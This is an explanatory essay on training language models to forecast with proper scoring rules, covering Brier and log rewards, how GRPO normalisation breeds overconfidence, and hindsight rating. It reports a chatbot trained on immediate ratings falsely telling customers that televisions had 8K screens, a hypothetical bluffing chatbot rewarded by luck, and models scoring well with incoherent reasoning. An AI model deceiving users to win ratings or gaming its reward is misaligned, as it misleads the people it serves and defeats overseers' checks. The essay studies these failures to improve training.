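Forecasting the real world is harder because even a perfect forecaster can't know the answer. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on resolved Polymarket questions, using the negative Brier score of its stated probability as the reward. Their earlier study, described in the first section, ranked pairs of forecasts by closeness to the outcome, which discards the size of each error.

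The training data started with 10,000 questions and news headlines from before each forecast, then grew by about 100,000 questions generated by a program. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions. Each of the trained model's forecasts is the average of seven attempts.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
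| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model of the time, but did not beat the market. Training on outcomes improved both accuracy and calibration, though one would fear that rewarding luck would make both worse.

Later studies had the model search for evidence during training instead of giving it a fixed set of headlines. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events, most of which it forecast on several dates before they resolved. On later events, its top choice was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6% before training. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, but it still scored worse than the crowd. This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the others here.

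Ye and colleagues also separated the effects of better research and better judgement by giving different models the same articles. Articles collected by the trained model improved forecasts by 0.011 to 0.016 points, depending on which model read them. When both versions read the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 points. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill missing from the 95% central-bank answer.

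The sample-size calculation shows why small differences between forecasters' scores are suspect. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions improved its calibration by 30% to 40%. The paper ranks the trained model ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, with scores of 0.254 and 0.256, where lower is better. A gap of 0.002 on so few questions is almost certainly noise. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.250, which is better than either model.

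Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that bad reasoning has a good chance of reaching the right answer, and training then reinforces it, as Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They had language models write roughly 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. These questions are much harder to get right by luck.

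On such questions, Damani and colleagues' reward discouraged exploration. An answer that has a 5% chance of being right, and says so, has an expected reward of 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than the zero for giving up. Chandak and colleagues therefore added another point for correctness, which raises the expected reward to 0.0525. Stating the true probability still maximizes the expected reward because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

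The choice of proper scoring rule matters too, although all of them reward honesty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with five different rules on 7,076 resolved questions. On 965 other questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 and a calibration error of 0.110. Training with either a Brier or a logarithmic reward lowered the Brier score to 0.165, while calibration error fell to 0.057 with the Brier reward and 0.043 with the logarithmic one. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% did worst, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095. Each rule was used in only one training run, so the ranking of the better rules could change if the training were repeated.

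The logarithmic reward worked here because the model could only state the probability of an event someone else had chosen, so it could not deliberately give a wrong answer. The researchers also limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% so that no single surprising outcome could cause an enormous penalty.

### How a training algorithm can undo a proper score

A proper scoring rule encourages honest probabilities only if the training algorithm preserves the sizes of the rewards. Many of these projects, including the one by Ma and colleagues, use GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The standard version also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which brings back the original problem.

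Suppose the model writes a 70% forecast and a 95% forecast, and the true chance of a rate cut is 70%. The 95% forecast scores 0.04 points above the group's average after a cut and 0.21 below it after a hold. Its average over both outcomes is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.21, or about −0.03, so training discourages the 95% forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two results into +1 and −1, and the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Training then favours the 95% forecast, as it does when raters choose whichever forecast came closer.

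Larger groups keep some information about size, but not enough. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the standard version's effective target probability. If a model's forecasts cluster closely around an honest 70%, the target is about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to 92%.

Experiments also link overconfidence to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that standard GRPO made models highly overconfident about chance outcomes, while two other algorithms with the same reward left them well calibrated. Ye and colleagues found that the division made probabilities worse but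 hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would not notice the problem.

### Showing raters the consequences

Scoring needs a number and an outcome, but much advice comes with neither. For such advice, there is a serious case for showing raters what happened, contrary to the earlier suggestion to hide it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rater who judges advice immediately has to predict its consequences, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. Training then rewards answers that create false hopes.

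One experiment used a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products, while the customer could not. In one set of training runs, a language model playing the customer compared two chatbots right after the conversation. In another, it made the comparison only after choosing whether to buy and learning whether the product met its needs. When a customer wanted an 8K screen and none of the televisions on offer had one, a chatbot trained on the immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained on the later ratings said that none did.

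Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. True utility is −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
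| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally well at first. One had misled its customers, but this became clear only from the consequences, so ratings collected before the outcome would not have shown the most important difference between the two.

This fits with the research on outcome bias if we consider what each outcome reveals. Baron and Hershey accepted outcomes as evidence about facts that the decision maker knew and the judge did not. The chatbot could see that the television lacked an 8K screen, so the customer's disappointment revealed a false statement rather than bad luck. In the central-bank example, a rater who has all the February evidence learns nothing more about the answer's quality from the March decision.

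Rating a shopping chatbot's answers in hindsight could still reward luck. Suppose a television's listing omits the resolution, and 60% of such televisions turn out to have 8K screens. A chatbot that claims "it has 8K" without knowing will please the customer 60% of the time. If each rater sees only one outcome, this bluff may earn higher ratings than the honest answer that the resolution isn't listed.

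Simulation can avoid this problem because a developer can run it many times. A rater who sees that 60 of 100 simulated customers were pleased and 40 were misled is judging the advice rather than one lucky purchase. Showing many outcomes would also help raters judge advice to skip a backup, since a single outcome usually hides the risk. For a forecast, though, the simulator would have to supply the probability that the model is trying to estimate. If the simulator produced a rate cut in 90% of runs, training would pull a model's honest forecast of 70% towards 90%.

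The training feedback came from a language model, not from people, and the human study covered ten shopping scenarios. The study shows that the chatbot trained with hindsight served people better, but it doesn't show that human raters who see consequences would give equally good labels.

### Questions a score can't reach

Many questions never resolve, such as whether a poem is moving or whether a different treatment would have saved a patient. Others resolve too late to be useful for training. The comparison of five scoring rules used forecasts of events 7 to 90 days ahead, so its results provide little evidence about calibration over a decade.

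Questions that resolve in time can be a biased sample. For example, "Will the minister resign before December?" resolves as yes if the minister resigns in May, but it can't resolve as no until December. If a dataset compiled in June includes only resolved questions, a model trained on it would learn to overestimate the probability of such events. For their test set, the researchers who trained the 14-billion-parameter model kept only questions originally scheduled to close before they compiled the data.

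The answers to old questions can also leak through the model's pretraining or through news articles that publishers later updated. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on questions that are still open, but it has to wait for them to resolve before giving the reward.

Hedges such as "probably" don't state a number, so they can't be scored directly. A developer could assign a number to each phrase, but people differ in what they mean by the same phrase. Training on numbers may partly carry over to words. Li and colleagues trained models to give percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Those levels separated right answers from wrong ones better than the levels given by models without this training, though not quite as well as percentages did. Li and colleagues also report that the improvement extends to implicit expressions of confidence.

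A model can also score well with bad reasoning. Like the forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, a model that always states the historical frequency of rate cuts could earn a decent reward without reading the news. The text can even become incoherent while the forecasts improve. When the 14-billion-parameter model was trained without the division by the standard deviation, some of its reasoning switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. Training required separate penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, because the Brier score depends only on the final number.
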